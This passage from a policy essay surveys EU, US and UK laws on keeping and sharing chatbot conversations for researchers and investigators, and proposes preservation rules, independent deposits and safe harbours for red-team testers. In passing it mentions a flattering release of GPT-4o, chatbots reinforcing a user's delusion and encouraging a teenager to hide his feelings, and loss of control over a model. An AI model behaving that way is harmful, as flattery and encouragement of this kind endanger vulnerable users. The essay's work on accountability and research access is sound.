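Article 40(4) is meant for data that outsiders cannot see, so privacy alone does not rule out her request. The Commission's examples include users' engagement histories, archives of moderated content and the results of tests on new features. She could therefore also ask for the results of trials like the one OpenAI ran before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The Commission's list does not mention chats with an AI model, but it is not exhaustive.

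Facebook's private messages are a discouraging precedent. The legal scholar Daphne Keller points out in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) that the Commission left them out of the company's designation. But those messages are between people, whereas the ChatGPT replies the psychologist wants to study come from OpenAI's own software.

Researchers without a university or similar institution can use Article 40(12), which covers data that is "publicly accessible" on the service. That could plausibly include shared links to ChatGPT conversations, but not chats that users kept private. Keller argues that an author's later deletion of a public post should not alone prevent researchers from using it, but that they must take the author's wish into account. By the same reasoning, a researcher who had saved a shared chat might be able to keep it after the user removed the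 link.

Researchers cannot use Article 40 to obtain a chat that OpenAI erased after 30 days. Under the delegated regulation, a company may object to a request because of "the non-existence of the requested data" or technical restrictions such as encryption. The regulator can check whether the reason is genuine and whether the lack of access is permanent. OpenAI's plan to encrypt chats so that it cannot read them could therefore prevent researchers from obtaining even chats that still exist.

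The regulator's deadline is 80 working days, or 16 weeks, after the psychologist applies. If a user deletes a chat on the day of the application, OpenAI can erase it nearly 12 weeks before that deadline. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation requires a company to preserve chats while an application is pending.

She could still ask for chats that users had kept, or for de-identified copies that OpenAI had exempted from deletion. OpenAI has software that looks for possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it could find candidate chats without handing over everyone's history. If too few remained, the regulator could at least require OpenAI to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its systems, under the law reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The regulator would then learn how OpenAI had tested for the problem, but not what ChatGPT had said to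 the man.

### The GDPR's exceptions for research

The GDPR permits more of this research than companies sometimes suggest. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided there are safeguards, such as removing names where the research does not need them. Data kept solely for research can also be stored longer than the original purpose would justify.

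Under Article 17(3)(d), a company can refuse a user's erasure request if erasing the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. This test is demanding, because removing one ordinary chat from a sample of a million would hardly affect a study, though removing one of only three known examples of a dangerous failure might seriously impair it.

When a regulator sends OpenAI a reasoned request, the delegated regulation treats sharing the data as a legal obligation, which gives the company a legal basis under the GDPR. The researcher needs her own legal basis and must assess the risks to the people in the data. Health information needs a further legal basis, and the GDPR provides one for research under EU or national law. Keller quotes Europe's data protection supervisor, who warned companies not to avoid accountability "on the pretext of safeguarding the rights of others".

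A company such as Anthropic could use these exceptions to justify keeping a small sample of chats for research, but they don't give researchers the power to make it keep any. A company that has promised to delete users' chats within 30 days would also have to change that promise openly before relying on the exceptions.

### Logs and incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams. These systems must automatically record events that help people trace their operation. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The logs need not contain the full text of every exchange. A general chatbot answering a question about a painkiller is usually not classed as high-risk.

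The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. They will normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, or ten if it involves a death. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This rule would help investigators reproduce a failure, but it protects the system more clearly than it protects old conversations.

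Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for companies to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. This would preserve a company's analysis of a chat that ended in a death, and perhaps the chat itself. But the reports go to officials, and the AI Act gives researchers no right to read them.

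### What American laws require

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. Senators first proposed one for social media in 2021, in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. State AI laws mostly require companies to report failures to officials and do not require them to open their records to researchers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law targets disasters, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A chatbot that strengthens one man's delusion would not normally meet the definition. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although the office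 will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and also focuses on severe risks.

Laws on companion chatbots more directly address the failures that families have described in court. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, without including anything that identifies a user. The count covers only referrals, so it would miss a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hide his feelings and never mentioned a crisis line. New York's companion law also requires a crisis procedure and reminders that the user is talking to software. Neither law requires operators to keep chats for researchers.

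The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand internal records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

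An FTC demand can stop deletion indirectly, because the agency normally tells recipients to suspend routine destruction of relevant material. If an incident began in a chat, the company may have to keep that chat, but only for as long as the investigation requires. The law keeps most of what the agency collects confidential. The reports of the 2026 demands mention neither a general duty to preserve users' chats nor access for researchers.

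American authorities can also ask a communications provider to preserve a particular account's records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order. This power comes from the Stored Communications Act. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI failed to show that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If it doesn't apply, police can't use these requests to stop deletion quickly.

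### A dead child's chats in Britain

Britain has a law designed to preserve data in cases much like Adam Raine's. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can help a coroner's investigation by requiring a service to provide information about a dead child's use of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added notices that order a service to keep such information before anyone has decided what to request.

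These powers cover some chatbots. In November 2024 Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act applies if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, or if the chatbot searches several websites or databases. ChatGPT searches the web and lets people share custom chatbots, so Ofcom can probably send OpenAI a notice. A companion app in which each user talks only to one invented character may have neither feature and so fall outside the Act. Even with ChatGPT, there could be a dispute over whether a private conversation belongs to the regulated part of the service, much as there could be under the DSA.

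In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content and to speed up the preservation of dead children's data. A duty to remove illegal content would not by itself oblige a companion app to save a child's last conversations, so the preservation rules would have to cover such apps too. The power also covers only children, so if a British adult killed someone after months of talking to a chatbot, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did, investigators would have to rely on ordinary police and court powers.

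The 2025 Act also allows ministers to give researchers access to data from regulated services, but they must first make detailed regulations.

| Law or power | What the company must do | Does it keep chats? | Who may see them or the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Share data on a regulator's request; applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 | No | Vetted researchers |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep event logs for at least six months; most duties start in December 2027 | Sometimes, if the log includes text | Authorities |
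| AI Act, most powerful models | Document and report serious incidents | Not expressly | Officials |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | No | Officials; public summaries from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Report the number of crisis referrals from July 2027 | No | State officials, who publish data |
| FTC demand | Supply the records requested | Relevant ones, during the investigation | FTC staff |
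| British preservation notice | Keep information about a dead child's use | Yes, if the service and the chats are covered | Ofcom and the coroner |

### Preserving a record after a serious report

None of these rules automatically protects a chat when someone reports a serious failure. A new rule could require the provider to suspend deletion as soon as it receives a credible report of a death, a serious injury or major damage by an agent. The provider would keep the conversation, the model version, the system prompt and any memory that influenced the answer, perhaps for a year. The British notices work similarly in cases involving children, but only after a public authority becomes involved.

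Letting reports halt deletion creates a privacy risk, because someone could use a report to stop another person's chats from being erased. An abusive former partner might claim that a woman's chatbot had endangered a child, hoping to obtain her conversations later. But preserving a chat does not entitle the person who reported it to read it. The provider could require evidence of harm, tell a living user about the report, and resume deletion after a fixed period unless an authority extended it. A user who was the only person harmed could also refuse preservation. These limits would not remove the risk entirely, since every extra month of storage gives hackers and lawyers more time to reach the chat.

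Such a rule could have protected any chats that Soelberg deleted in his last week, if police had reported the killing to OpenAI before the company erased them. It would not have helped the man on the blood thinner if he had used a temporary chat and taken two months to connect his bleeding with Claude's answer, because the chat would already have been erased.

### Depositing chats with an independent body

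A provider could deposit a small random sample of chats with an independent body, such as a public archive or a statistics office, instead of keeping the sample itself. The body would choose which researchers to admit to a secure research room, so the company could not turn away a critic or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. The body could also hold incident records, but researchers would have to keep these separate from the random sample when estimating how often models fail.

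A deposit law would create another copy of people's most private conversations, in one place and controlled by a body they did not choose. The police might want it for criminal cases, and a future government might want it for worse purposes. The best precedent for protecting it is the American census, because the law bars the use of individual answers in court. A deposit law could give chats the same protection and limit how long the archive kept them. It could also let users opt out, though that would bring back some of the selection bias that a random sample avoids.

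Legal protection would not stop a hacker. If legislators found that risk unacceptable, the company could keep the sample encrypted on its own servers while the independent body held the key, so that neither could read the chats without the other. A more limited scheme would deposit only a hash of each incident record, which would let a court check later whether the company had altered the record. That would expose almost nothing about the user, but it would not stop the company from erasing the record.

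### Protecting researchers who test the models

Researchers who test a model themselves do not need other people's chats, but tests for dangerous answers can look like abuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, describes how companies' terms of service discourage this testing, since a researcher who breaks them may lose an account or face legal action. A researcher who loses an account may also lose the chat history that recorded the failure.

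Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting problems (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). They also suggest two ways to keep companies from favouring friendly researchers: independent institutions could approve applicants, or companies could offer a transparent way to appeal against suspensions.

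The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes three measures for handling faults after someone finds them: standard reports that describe the system and how to reproduce the problem, company programmes for accepting these reports, and a centre that passes them on to other developers whose models may share the fault. A standard report would preserve many of the details that a screenshot leaves out, and the centre would still have a copy if the researcher's account were closed.

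The privacy objection is that a tester might trick a model into revealing someone's personal information, or that a criminal who did so might claim to be a researcher. The protection should therefore apply only to people who stop when they find private data, report it, and keep or publish no more than they need. A criminal who sold the data would not be protected. Otherwise, the proposal reduces users' privacy very little, because most of the chats are the researchers' own.

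American law does not yet provide this protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support an exemption for people who bypass a model's safeguards to study it, partly because account suspensions come from companies' terms of service rather than copyright law. The DSA may help more in Europe. Keller notes that the Commission has treated bans on scraping in platforms' terms as a likely breach of Article 40(12). Nobody has yet established that the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks are "publicly accessible", but if regulators decide they are, OpenAI might have to allow systematic testing by qualified researchers from January 2027.
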